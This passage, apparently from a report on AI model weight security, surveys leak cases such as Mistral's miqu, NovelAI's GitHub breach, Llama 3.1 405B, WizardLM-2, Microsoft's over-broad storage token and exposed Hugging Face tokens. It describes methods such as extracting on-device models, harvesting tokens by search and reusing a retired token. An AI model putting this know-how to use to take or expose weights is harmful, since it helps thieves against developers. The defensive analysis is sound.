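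Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered the question on X on 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. (A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer identify who received a copy.) Mistral had made the model to start working quickly with a few customers, retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. Meta had published Llama 2 the previous summer for anyone to download. The main training run ended in late September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

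The only public evidence that a customer's employee leaked the model is Mensch's statement. He had a motive to blame a customer instead of his own staff, but his account was not flattering to Mistral either. He said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which is odd for a model that came close to GPT-4 in at least one test. He did not name the employee or the customer. He may have identified the customer from the watermark, but if the employee knew about the watermark, it did not deter them.

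### Why customers receive weights

A company can give customers early access to a model without giving them its weights. Anthropic confirmed in March 2026 that it was testing Claude Mythos, and told Fortune (2026) that it was working with a small group of early-access customers, "as is standard practice across the industry". In its statement, Anthropic did not mention giving these customers the weights.

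Mistral seems to have handed over the weights to save time. It did not open its API to the public until December 2023, so sending the files may have been the quickest way to let a customer try the model that autumn. This is an inference from the dates, but it fits Mensch's explanation that the company wanted to start work quickly. If this is right, the leak happened partly because Mistral was a young company, and a developer with an established API would have had less reason to take the same risk.

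Some customers have more lasting reasons to want a model on their own premises. When Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models this way, Google Cloud wrote that organisations with strict requirements on regulation, sovereignty, latency or data volume had been unable to use the latest AI because they had to keep their data on site. Sovereignty here means a government's insistence that certain data stay in the country, and latency is the delay before an answer arrives. Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* lists patient records, financial transactions and classified government information as examples of such data. Dave Driggers, who runs the cloud company Cirrascale, also mentioned drug discovery and said that models behind public APIs respond at uneven speeds, which is a problem for some business software. Google, NVIDIA and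 Cirrascale all sell equipment or services for this purpose, but NTIA had noted the same demand in healthcare and finance.

Once a customer has the weights as an ordinary file, the developer can rely only on the contract. The developer can require confidentiality, limit how many staff have access and claim damages for a breach. This is a better position than Meta had with LLaMA, because a business has assets and wants to keep buying from its supplier. But a contract puts pressure mainly on the company, and an employee who leaks the file may care little about the company's interests. The customer can discipline the employee afterwards, but that does not recover the file.

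Mistral limited its losses, perhaps unintentionally, by sharing only a quantised version of the model with its partners, according to a user in the Hugging Face discussion. Several others begged for the original 16-bit weights, and one concluded that miqudev didn't have them. Users had already converted the leaked copy back to a 16-bit format, but another commenter pointed out that the original would be better, because conversion does not restore the precision that quantisation removed. Mistral therefore still had the best version to itself, but the compressed one was good enough for most people. One user ran it on a rented server that cost $30 a month and got answers to short prompts in under a minute.

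### Mistral's response

Mensch also responded on the model's Hugging Face page. The activity list on his profile, *Arthur Mensch*, shows that his account opened a pull request there titled *Might consider attribution*. He was suggesting, apparently as a joke, that miqudev, the uploader, credit Mistral.

Mistral is not publicly known to have demanded the files' removal. The page was still up when VentureBeat wrote about the confirmation, and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to remove it. About six months later, the thread was still in Mensch's activity list and had 106 comments. Meta, by contrast, had asked websites to take down LLaMA, and Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to act against a leaked copy of SDXL 0.9.

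An ordinary user did ask Hugging Face, in a discussion thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, to delete miqu unless the uploader explained where it came from, out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI. The user warned that leaving the model up would set a precedent that discouraged other companies from contributing. Most replies were hostile or facetious. One user promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and another announced a torrent. A third asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before doing anything, since the company did not seem to mind.

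Mensch did not explain why Mistral left the files alone, but several reasons are plausible. The model was old, and he said the company had made good progress since and told readers to "stay tuned". Mistral released a stronger closed model, Mistral Large, less than a month later. People had also threatened to re-upload the files, which suggests that a takedown would have achieved little by then.

Goodwill probably mattered as well. Mistral had built its reputation on models that anyone could download, and the people in the thread were potential customers or employees. Many thanked Mensch. One wrote that leaking models was "uncool" but that they loved how Mistral had handled it. A lawyer's letter would have risked that goodwill to protect a model that Mistral had already surpassed.

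Mistral's tolerance also led to further demands. After the first jokes, users began asking for the full-precision weights, arguing that Mistral had nothing left to protect. One angry commenter objected that the model was stolen and that Mistral might have had good reasons to hold it back, such as unfixed faults. The commenter complained that people were demanding more even though Mistral had let the model stay. Others pointed out that a company cannot live on donations. The requests did not produce a licence either, though one user proposed "apache-2.0-but-leaked", a play on the permissive Apache licence that Mistral used for its open models. Without permission, a careful business could not use the leaked model, although hobbyists could ignore the problem.

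The model's age seems to me the best explanation, because Mistral had little to lose from the other choices once it had replaced the model. Its good humour is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to the loss of its newest model.

### Models inside apps and browsers

Mistral gave its model to a few companies, but the maker of a phone app may give one to everyone who installs it. Running a model on the phone lets the app work offline, keeps photographs and recordings off the developer's servers and saves the cost of those servers. It also puts a copy of the weights on each user's phone, though the user may not know it.

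Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how well app makers protected such models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google's store and two Chinese ones and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 apps, or 41 percent, stored their models without encryption, so that anyone who unpacked the app could take them. Google's store did worst. Only 26 percent of its machine-learning apps protected their models, compared with 59 and 66 percent in the Chinese stores. Counting models instead of apps, 4,254 out of 6,522 had no protection. (The paper gives this as 77 percent, but the two numbers come to 65 percent.)

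Encryption offered limited protection because an app has to decrypt its model to use it, and it does so on a phone that belongs to the user. The researchers extracted models from 66 percent of protected apps with techniques they called unsophisticated. They chose simple techniques to estimate what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do. The 66 percent seems to describe only the apps they attacked, since the 18 distinct models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, which they put at 43 percent of all protected apps.

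A few models affected many apps because app makers often buy them from specialist suppliers. One encrypted model, which checked that a live person was in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts such a model from one app can study it to find a photograph or video that fools it. The same trick may work on every other app that uses the model, including apps that rely on it to let people into their accounts. For the supplier, the loss is mainly commercial. The researchers estimated that a stolen model could cost or save someone millions of dollars, depending on the app's revenue and the model's price.

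Most of the study shows that theft was easy, but not that it was common. The best hint of actual misuse is the 60 cases the researchers found in which different companies used the same licence for a supplier's model, including one licence shared by 12 companies. The researchers thought this was probably illegal. Some of the companies may have had an arrangement with the supplier that outsiders could not see, but it is hard to explain all the cases that way.

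These figures are out of date, since they cover apps from 2020 or earlier, whose models did narrow jobs such as reading bank cards or recognising faces. Developers have since begun to put general language models on personal devices.

Google's Gemini Nano, the smallest Gemini model, is the most widely distributed example. In May 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported that the Chrome browser was downloading the model to desktop computers by default, as a poorly explained file of several gigabytes. Google responded that it was rolling out a setting to delete the model. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, a Google post about the software that runs its models on these products, put the products' combined reach at hundreds of millions of devices. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, the browser checks for a new version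 of the model whenever it starts, and checks daily for small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to particular tasks. Google can therefore replace the copy inside the browser, but not one that a user has saved elsewhere.

At least one user has posted what they described as Gemini Nano, taken from Chrome, on Hugging Face and said that it would run outside the browser. The uploader seemed unsure what they had. They first described it as a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, and later wrote that it appeared to have had some such training.

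Whether this was a leak is debatable. Google had let Chrome's users hold the weights but presumably had not invited them to republish them, so the uploader's position is a little like that of the person who leaked LLaMA. But Meta was trying to choose who received its model, and anyone can get Gemini Nano by installing a free browser. Competitors also learned little from the upload if a comment in the source code of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, is right. The comment describes the browser's model as "Gemma-based", and Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. The comment is not a full account of how Google made the model, but it would make sense for the company to install a model on so many computers only if copies would do it little harm.

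### Closed models on customers' premises

Google has also begun to put larger models, which it does not publish, on customers' premises. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that customers could run Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro through Google Distributed Cloud, the company's system for running its cloud software outside its own data centers. The weights are on a machine in the customer's building, but Google aims to keep the customer from reading or copying them.

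The technology is called confidential computing. Normally, someone who controls a computer can inspect its memory. With confidential computing, the hardware keeps a protected program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so even the computer's administrator should see only scrambled data. Sun and colleagues had noted that phones could not easily protect models this way, because more than half of the apps they studied relied on the graphics chip, which the phone's protected area could not access efficiently. SiliconANGLE reported that Google's system covers graphics processors as well as ordinary ones.

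According to Google Cloud, a customer for the internet-connected version buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and sends Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs inside a "confidential virtual machine", a protected environment separate from the rest of the server. Google continually checks that this environment and its software are intact, a procedure called remote attestation. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machine shuts down until the connection is restored.

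These measures address what went wrong with miqu. An employee can send prompts to the model but should have no readable file to upload, and the model should stop working if a customer disconnects the server from the internet and takes it away. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware, while Google manages the software. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the design is meant to protect both the model weights and the customer's prompts. Customers may be more willing to accept the restrictions because the same technology protects their prompts.

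For customers that will not allow any outside connection, Cirrascale offers Gemini on machines that can be fully "air-gapped", or cut off from other networks. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), based largely on an interview with Driggers, reported that a preview began in April 2026. He emphasised that this was the full model, on hardware that belonged to Cirrascale or the customer, not Google. By his account, the weights exist only in the server's temporary memory and vanish when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down and records the violation, and the customer must send it back. To update the model, the customer either connects briefly to Google over a private line or replaces the whole server.

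VentureBeat concluded that not even the customer could extract the weights, but that is a seller's claim, not the result of an independent attempt to break in. The connected version's shutdown mechanism depends on regular contact with Google, which an air-gapped server cannot maintain, so the developer has to rely on the machine's own protections. A dishonest customer would have the hardware in its own building and plenty of time to work on it. Still, defeating encrypted memory and tamper detection is much harder than copying a file, which was apparently all that Mistral's leaker had to do. An impulsive employee would be unlikely to manage it, but a government might.

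OpenAI has placed a model with a customer that has unusual security of its own. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. An OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the model o3, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on LessWrong.

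In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado. The laboratory had moved the machine to a classified network and shares it with scientists at two other national laboratories. The briefcases and guards protected the weights only in transit. Neither the announcement nor the quoted passage mentions confidential computing, so it is unclear whether the administrators could copy the file. OpenAI may be relying on the customer's staff, as Mistral did, but these staff have security clearances, and nobody can upload a file to Hugging Face from their network.

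## Break-in at a code repository: NovelAI, 2022

On 6 October 2022, the company behind the subscription service NovelAI announced that someone had broken into its code repository. It had begun selling access to its image models three days earlier, and people outside the company were soon running them on their own computers. NovelAI had not sent the weights to researchers or customers, who could use the models only through its website. Of the main cases in this report, this is the only one known to have begun with a break-in to the developer's systems.

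### What NovelAI sold

NovelAI belongs to Anlatan, a US company formed in June 2021. NovelAI began as a tool for writing stories. Anlatan made the tool's text models by fine-tuning models that EleutherAI had published. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan added an image generator called NovelAI Diffusion, which specialised in anime-style images.

Anlatan built the generator on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone had been able to download for only six weeks. It may have started work before the public release, since NovelAI had early access to the model through an arrangement with Stability AI, according to Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage*.

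Anlatan trained its image models on pictures from Danbooru, a site where people post anime drawings, often without the artists' permission. Danbooru's operators said they had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing. Anlatan trained one model on a smaller, cleaner set of pictures and another on the full set. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, part of its user documentation, describes the first as more predictable and the second as more varied and better at "cruder concepts".

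Anlatan also changed how Stable Diffusion processes a prompt. Stable Diffusion passes the user's words through the layers of a text model called CLIP, which turns them into numbers, and uses the last layer's numbers to guide the picture. NovelAI explained in a blog post that it had used the second-to-last layer instead, as Google had done in its image model Imagen. Because NovelAI trained its model on that layer's numbers, anyone who copied the weights and ran them in ordinary Stable Diffusion software, which uses the last layer, would probably get worse pictures.

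Because the base model was public, the weights' value came from Anlatan's choice of pictures, its training and its changes to the design. These additions were most of the product Anlatan sold by subscription. Someone with the weights and a good gaming computer could make the same pictures without paying. There was plenty of demand. By 13 October, the Japanese art site Pixiv had 2,111 works tagged with NovelAI's name, though people may have made some of them with leaked copies.

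### The breach and the files

Anlatan announced on NovelAI's Twitter account that an intruder had got into its GitHub repository and that NovelAI's source code had leaked. A repository is an online folder where programmers keep a project's code and the history of changes to it. Anlatan's was private, so only accounts it had approved were supposed to have access.

The leak included NovelAI's image model as well as code. About a week later, Analytics India Magazine reported that a 4chan user had extracted the model and that copies had spread across the internet, so anyone could make the pictures NovelAI had reserved for paying customers. People shared the files by torrent.

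Anlatan confirmed the loss of a model in a copyright complaint that GitHub (2022) published at the end of November. The company accused a GitHub user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user had posted links to the leaked software and a copy of part of Anlatan's backend, the programs that run on its servers and deliver its service to customers. Anlatan said the original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to open. The company swore to the complaint's accuracy under penalty of perjury, which makes it better evidence of what leaked than descriptions on message boards.

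It is less clear whether NovelAI's text models also leaked. Anlatan wrote of "our model" without saying which one. If the text models did leak, outsiders would have gained something similar to what they gained from the image models, since Anlatan had made at least its early text models by fine-tuning models that were already public.

Customers had reason to worry about their own data, because people use NovelAI to write private fiction. Their stories and payment details are not publicly known to have surfaced with the models, although an intruder who copied such records might not have published them. Anlatan complained to GitHub only about its software, but a copyright complaint would not normally cover customer records. The company advertised encrypted servers. It had also said that it did not store generated images on its servers, so the intruder should not have found customers' pictures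 there.

### How one account can expose code and weights

The accounts that can open a private repository usually belong to employees, contractors, and automated programs that test or install the code. An intruder who gets the password or access token for any one of these accounts can read whatever that account can read. Copying an entire repository does not look especially suspicious, because programmers do it whenever they set up a new computer.

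The weights may be in the repository too. Keeping them with the code is convenient for a small team, but it requires GitHub's add-on for large files, because GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes and a full Stable Diffusion checkpoint is about four gigabytes.

More often, the weights are stored elsewhere and the code contains the means to reach them. A program that runs a model has to load the weights from storage, which requires an address and usually a password or key. A programmer in a hurry may write the key directly into the code, so anyone who steals the code also gets the key. In *GitHub code signing certificates stolen but will be revoked this week*, the security company Sophos warned that private repositories might contain credentials for other systems. Security specialists call an intruder's move from one system to another "lateral movement".

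A similar breach hit GitHub itself in April 2022, six months before the NovelAI breach. Attackers used stolen OAuth tokens, which let one application act on a user's behalf in another, to download private repositories from several organisations, including those of NPM, GitHub's library of software packages. Dissent (2022), in *Nearly 100,000 NPM Users’ credentials stolen in the April OAuth token attack*, relayed a report that the attackers had allegedly found a key to Amazon's cloud service in this way. They then stole the credentials of nearly 100,000 NPM users.

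Stealing a company's code does not always give an intruder access to its other systems. In December 2022, GitHub alerted Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, to suspicious access to Okta's code repositories. Okta (2022) concluded that someone had copied its code but had not got into its service, and told customers that they did not need to do anything. If Anlatan had stored its weights separately and kept the keys to that storage out of its code, the intruder might have taken only the code.

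Anlatan has not said publicly how the intruder got in, or whether the weights were in the repository itself or on another system the intruder reached from it. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the 4chan user had used "an exploit on GitHub", but gave no source. If this means a flaw in GitHub's own software, it would be surprising, because it should have exposed many other companies' private code too. A stolen password or token is a simpler explanation. Anlatan described the event as a hack, but the public evidence does not rule out someone who already had access, such as a contractor.

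The intruder's identity is also unknown. The 4chan user may have broken in or may only have passed on files that someone else took. Whoever it was gave the models away, so money was probably not the main motive. Anlatan does not appear to have named a suspect, and there is no public record of a prosecution.

Better security could have prevented this leak because Anlatan, unlike Meta with LLaMA, did not need to share its weights outside the company. It could have limited access to the few employees and servers that needed it, replaced access keys regularly and set an alert for unusually large downloads. Encrypting the stored files would also have helped, unless the intruder found the decryption key. These measures are common, but a young company in the week of a popular launch may well have had more urgent work.

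Larger companies have made related mistakes. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a key exposed on GitHub gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models at Elon Musk's company xAI. The key let people use the models through an API but not download them. Code repositories also remain a target. Wiz's *TeamPCP claims breach of internal GitHub repositories* reports that GitHub detected an intruder in its internal repositories in May 2026. GitHub said at the time that it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected customers' repositories.

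### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111

Many people who ran Stable Diffusion at home used a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. It let them use buttons and sliders in a web browser instead of typing commands. After the leak, the developer added support for NovelAI's files.

This support was useful because Anlatan had modified Stable Diffusion. When NovelAI later published one of the models itself, it told people that some software would need an option called "CLIP skip" set to 2. This makes the program use the output of CLIP's second-to-last layer, as NovelAI had done in training. AUTOMATIC1111 did not distribute the leaked model by adding such options to his interface, since they contain no weights, but he did make the leaked files more useful to people who had them.

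NovelAI's team went further and accused him of stealing its code. According to Analytics India Magazine, the team had found that some code used with its model also appeared in his program. The magazine called the allegations unfounded because his code was open source and he had released it before NovelAI released its own.

That defence may be right for some of the code. The magazine did not identify the disputed passage, and both programs drew on the published Stable Diffusion code, so each could have inherited the same lines. But he had no reason to write any code specifically for running the leaked model before the leak, so the order of release cannot show whether he copied that code from NovelAI or wrote it himself after working out what the model needed. He could have learned some of this legitimately, because NovelAI published its blog post about the changes within days of the breach.

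Stability AI took NovelAI's side. It removed AUTOMATIC1111 from the Stable Diffusion communities on Discord and Reddit, and took down a link to his program on Reddit. A volunteer who was still a minor had created both communities. According to Analytics India Magazine, Stability AI had told the volunteer that the Reddit forum's original moderators could stay, but then removed all except the volunteer and one other person. It also banned some users.

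The takeover went badly for Stability AI. Forum members regarded AUTOMATIC1111 as one of their own, and the company had built its reputation on giving its model away. Within days, its new head of strategy, David Ha, wrote on the forum that Stability AI would give up control and reinstate the moderators. He admitted that the company was young and needed to learn how to behave on social media. Later that month, Stability AI complained about Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then dropped the complaint.

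Stability AI had some reason to support a business partner whose model had just been stolen. However, banning the developer did nothing to recover the files, and people could find his program without the forum. Stability AI also confused two separate complaints. Copying proprietary code would have wronged NovelAI even if its model had never leaked, but a program can open a leaked file without containing stolen code. Stability AI banned the developer before anyone had publicly established whether he had copied code or only made his program compatible with the leaked files.

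### NovelAI after the leak

NovelAI survived the break-in. In March 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave announced that Anlatan was among its first customers to use Nvidia's H100 chips, then the newest for AI. Anlatan used them to train its own language model. In mid-2026, NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* still described a working service for anime pictures and stories.

After the leak, Anlatan kept releasing better models than the ones that had leaked. It trained the second version of its anime model on larger pictures, which raised the standard portrait size from 512 by 768 pixels to 832 by 1216, more than two and a half times as many pixels. According to NovelAI's description, in a copy on Hugging Face, that version was based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anlatan built the third version on SDXL. Subscribers also did not need the expensive graphics card and technical knowledge required to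 run the leaked files.

Anlatan trained the fourth version of its model from scratch, no longer building on a public one. A leak of that version would expose more of the company's work than the 2022 leak did, because outsiders have no public model from which to start rebuilding it.

Anlatan later published the old models itself. NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*, the official page for the model trained on the full set of pictures, dates from August 2024, almost two years after the breach. The company also released the model trained on the smaller set, an early model for drawing animal characters, and later the second version of its anime model. By then it no longer offered the first models to subscribers, and hobbyists had long since combined the leaked weights with other models.

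NovelAI's official version of the full model contains only the network that removes noise from the picture and the part that converts between pixels and Stable Diffusion's compressed images. People have to take the remaining components from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is free. Leaving these components out makes the download smaller.

NovelAI said it was releasing the weights for research and personal use. Users must comply with both the licence that came with Stable Diffusion and a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use and requires anyone who shares a modified version to do so on the same terms. Hobbyists now had permission to use roughly what others had been using without authorisation since 2022. Companies still could not lawfully use NovelAI's weights to build a competing website that sold pictures.

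## Files exposed by mistake: early uploads, open storage and leaked credentials

An intruder got into a private repository to take NovelAI's models, but companies have also exposed AI files by accident, for example by uploading a model too early or sharing a link that opens far more than they intended. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B and WizardLM-2 seem to have spread after mistakes of this kind. In other cases, security researchers found files that outsiders could have taken, but there is little evidence that anyone else took them.

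### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. That day, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, from the newsletter GenAI360, reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face the day before and that people could download it through 4chan. According to a Chinese blog post about the release, *最大405B:Llama-3.1 发布,第一时间详解* (2024), a suspected early copy appeared on Hugging Face, drew some attention on Twitter and became unavailable, but by then someone had turned it into a torrent.

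The upload may have been public by mistake. According to NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, the Hugging Face page disappeared, apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time. This is only a guess, and a deliberate leaker could also have used Hugging Face, as miqu's leaker did. But people outside Meta probably had the files for legitimate reasons. Meta announced that developers could use the new models immediately on its partners' platforms, so some partners must have received the weights in advance.

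The torrent very probably contained the real weights. The best evidence is its size, which the Chinese business site Yfchuhai put at about 820 gigabytes. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, within about 1 percent of that figure. A fake could have been the same size, but Meta published the real files a day later, and anyone with the torrent could then compare them.

Test scores for the new models leaked at about the same time, which confused some of the reporting. Neowin reported in *Leaked benchmarks suggest Meta Llama 3.1 405B model may outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) that the scores had appeared on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. The investment platform LongPort traced a leak to a GitHub page of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and was probably referring to the scores. Outsiders could use the scores to judge the model's performance,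 but not to run it.

The early copy was of little use to most people. At 100 megabits per second, 820 gigabytes takes about 18 hours to download, which would have used up most of the head start. Running the model at full precision also required at least eleven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By the time someone had arranged that hardware, Meta was offering the same model with a licence.

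### gpt-oss

The evidence that OpenAI's gpt-oss models leaked is much weaker. OpenAI released the two models on 5 August 2025, the date on its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Shortly before, developers shared screenshots of Hugging Face repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names. The repositories had already disappeared, but OpenAI staff were members of the accounts that owned them, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. A configuration file had also leaked.

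A configuration file is a short text file that describes a model's architecture, including details such as the number of layers. For the gpt-oss models, it also gives the number of experts, the small networks within each layer. Each layer contains many experts but sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI seems to have taken the leak lightly. In *Introducing gpt-oss*, it included a sample prompt saying that some details about the model had leaked "in the last couple days" and asking the model to work out how many experts it had in each layer.

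The configuration file on OpenAI's official download page for *gpt-oss-120b* is only 377 bytes long, while the first of the seven weight files is 10.5 gigabytes, about 28 million times as large. The deleted repositories may have held weights too, and someone may have started to download them. Outsiders learned the architecture a few days early, but there is no public sign that a working copy of the model circulated before the launch, so gpt-oss should not count as a weight leak on present evidence.

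### WizardLM-2

WizardLM-2 shows how little time people need to copy a model. A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced the family of three models on Monday 15 April 2024. On its Hugging Face account, WizardLM, the team said that the largest and smallest were available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that the third, with 70 billion weights, would follow in the coming days. By the team's own tests, the largest was "highly competitive" with the best closed models of the time.

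Microsoft deleted the weights from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours, Android Authority reported. The team apologised to users who asked where the models had gone. It said it had missed the required toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure well. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again, but does not appear to have done so.

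By then, several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. At least one business, OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, also had a copy. OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that Microsoft had withdrawn the largest model almost as fast as OctoAI could put it on its servers. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the public Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it.

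Microsoft withdrew the other two models a few hours after they were uploaded, too late to stop outsiders from copying them. The team had not yet uploaded the 70-billion-weight model, so there was no file to copy, and it does not seem to have surfaced since.

As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is debatable whose permission counted. The researchers chose to publish WizardLM-2, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) summarised a report in which an employee said company policy required approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board first. If only the board could decide for Microsoft, this was a leak. "Withdrawn release" seems the fairer description, however, because the team published the models on Microsoft's own Hugging Face page, users could not have known about a missed internal test, and the Apache licence is worded as irrevocable. Microsoft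 still had no more power over the remaining copies than Meta had over LLaMA.

The missed test does not mean that the model was dangerous, and anyone could already download the Mistral model it was built on. The episode would have been more serious if the model had had an alarming problem that the board would have found.

### Microsoft's open storage account

Another group of Microsoft AI researchers exposed files for much longer. Their public GitHub repository offered free image-recognition models, which visitors downloaded through a signed link like the one Meta sent to approved LLaMA users. On Azure, such a link contains a code called a shared access signature (SAS) token. The token's creator chooses which files it gives access to, what the holder can do with them and when it expires.

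The researchers' token gave access to the entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reported that the account held 38 terabytes of private data besides the public models. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

The researchers first posted a token in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, they replaced it with one that was valid until 2051. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 and told Microsoft, which cancelled the token two days later. If the first token gave as much access as its replacement, the account had been open for almost three years. Microsoft (2023) recommends that such tokens last an hour or less.

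Microsoft regularly rescans its public repositories for exposed credentials, and its scanner had found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft said the exposure had put no customer data or other internal services at risk, but Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups. Both statements could be true, because the backups belonged to people who had since left the company and whose passwords may no longer have worked.

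Wiz did not report finding any unpublished models in the account. The greater danger to the models there was tampering, because the token allowed its holder to overwrite files as well as read them. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced one with a malicious version that ran code on the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's download page.

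### Access tokens in public code

Programmers sometimes leave Hugging Face access tokens in published code, where outsiders can find them without breaking into anything. In November 2023, Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens, and Lanyado (2023) reports the results in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*.

Hugging Face tokens start with the same short prefix, which makes them easy to search for. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of any search, so the researchers repeated the search with every possible pair of letters after the prefix. They then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that reports whether it is valid, who owns it and what it allows.

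The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 let the holder change files, and 77 of those let the holder change files in an organisation's repositories. The researchers could have altered Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom language models. To prove it, they created a repository named "test" in Meta's account.

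The risk of a weight leak lay with the private models, although these famous ones attracted most of the attention. Anyone could already download Pythia and Bloom, and Meta gave Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, so the danger to them was tampering, as with Microsoft's storage account. Lanyado wrote that the tokens would have let the researchers "steal" more than 10,000 private models. It is unclear how valuable these were, since a private repository can hold a student's abandoned experiment or a company's best model.

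The researchers downloaded one private Microsoft model using an older type of token that Hugging Face had supposedly retired. Hugging Face's software rejected the token at login, but the researchers changed a few lines of that software and found that the token could still read files. This was technically a small weight leak, because the model reached people Microsoft had not authorised. Lasso reported the flaw, and Hugging Face fixed it. Many of the affected companies cancelled their tokens the same day.

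Lasso sells security products for AI systems, so it had a commercial reason to make the findings sound alarming. Its counts are still useful because the researchers tested whether the tokens worked. The findings also show the risk of keeping many companies' private models in one place. The same risk arises when someone breaks into the host itself, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Exposure and confirmed copying

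A file is exposed if an outsider could copy it. To show that someone did, investigators need a record of the download or a copy found elsewhere. Copies of Llama 3.1 405B and WizardLM-2 turned up within hours or days. There is no such evidence for Microsoft's storage account, and the only known download made with the Hugging Face tokens is Lasso's own.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an owner may have no way to check. According to Wiz, Azure does not record when someone creates the type of token that Microsoft's researchers used. It logs each use only if the owner has turned on logging for that storage account, which costs extra. Azure keeps summary figures by default, but only for 93 days, and the link had been public for almost three years. Microsoft said its investigation found no risk to customers, but it did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had opened the files.

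Outside researchers cannot always check what a leaked token exposed. In Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, about another overly broad Azure token, Microsoft warns that using a token to read other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme. Researchers are expected to report the token without reading the data. This protects the owner's privacy, but the public may never learn what was exposed.

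None of the known accidents at leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026 involved a download of weights. The exposed xAI key let people use private models but not copy them. Anthropic's publishing system exposed documents, and the company separately and accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

Copying is better documented for a much smaller accident in 2026, which also did not involve weights. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied language models' recommendations of software packages that do not exist. An attacker can create a malicious package under one of the invented names and wait for someone to install it, so the researchers disclosed their list of names privately. A day later, on 30 April, they mistakenly put the full list in a public repository and archived it on Zenodo, a site for sharing research data.

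The researchers noticed the mistake on 23 July, after 84 days, when Zenodo's counter showed 20 downloads. Three days later, while the list was still in the current version of the repository, someone outside the team made a public copy of the whole repository, and that copy remained online. The researchers could not know what the 20 downloaders wanted or whether others had copied the list from the repository, so they decided to treat the list as public from the first day.

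## How a leaked model spreads and becomes usable

Few people use a leaked model in the form the leaker posts. Volunteers copy the files to faster hosts, convert them to run on ordinary computers, train the model to do new things and combine it with other models. The developer can pressure the companies that host copies, but most of the later work happens on private machines.

### Torrents and mirrors

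LLaMA first spread as a torrent. Someone who starts a torrent publishes a list of the pieces that make up a folder, with a checksum for each piece (a short number computed from its contents). Other people's computers then find one another, swap pieces and use the checksums to reject damaged or altered ones. Because the files were spread across many people's computers, Meta could only ask websites to delete links to the torrent, and anyone could post a link again. A torrent stops working if people stop sharing it, but there was little chance of that with LLaMA.

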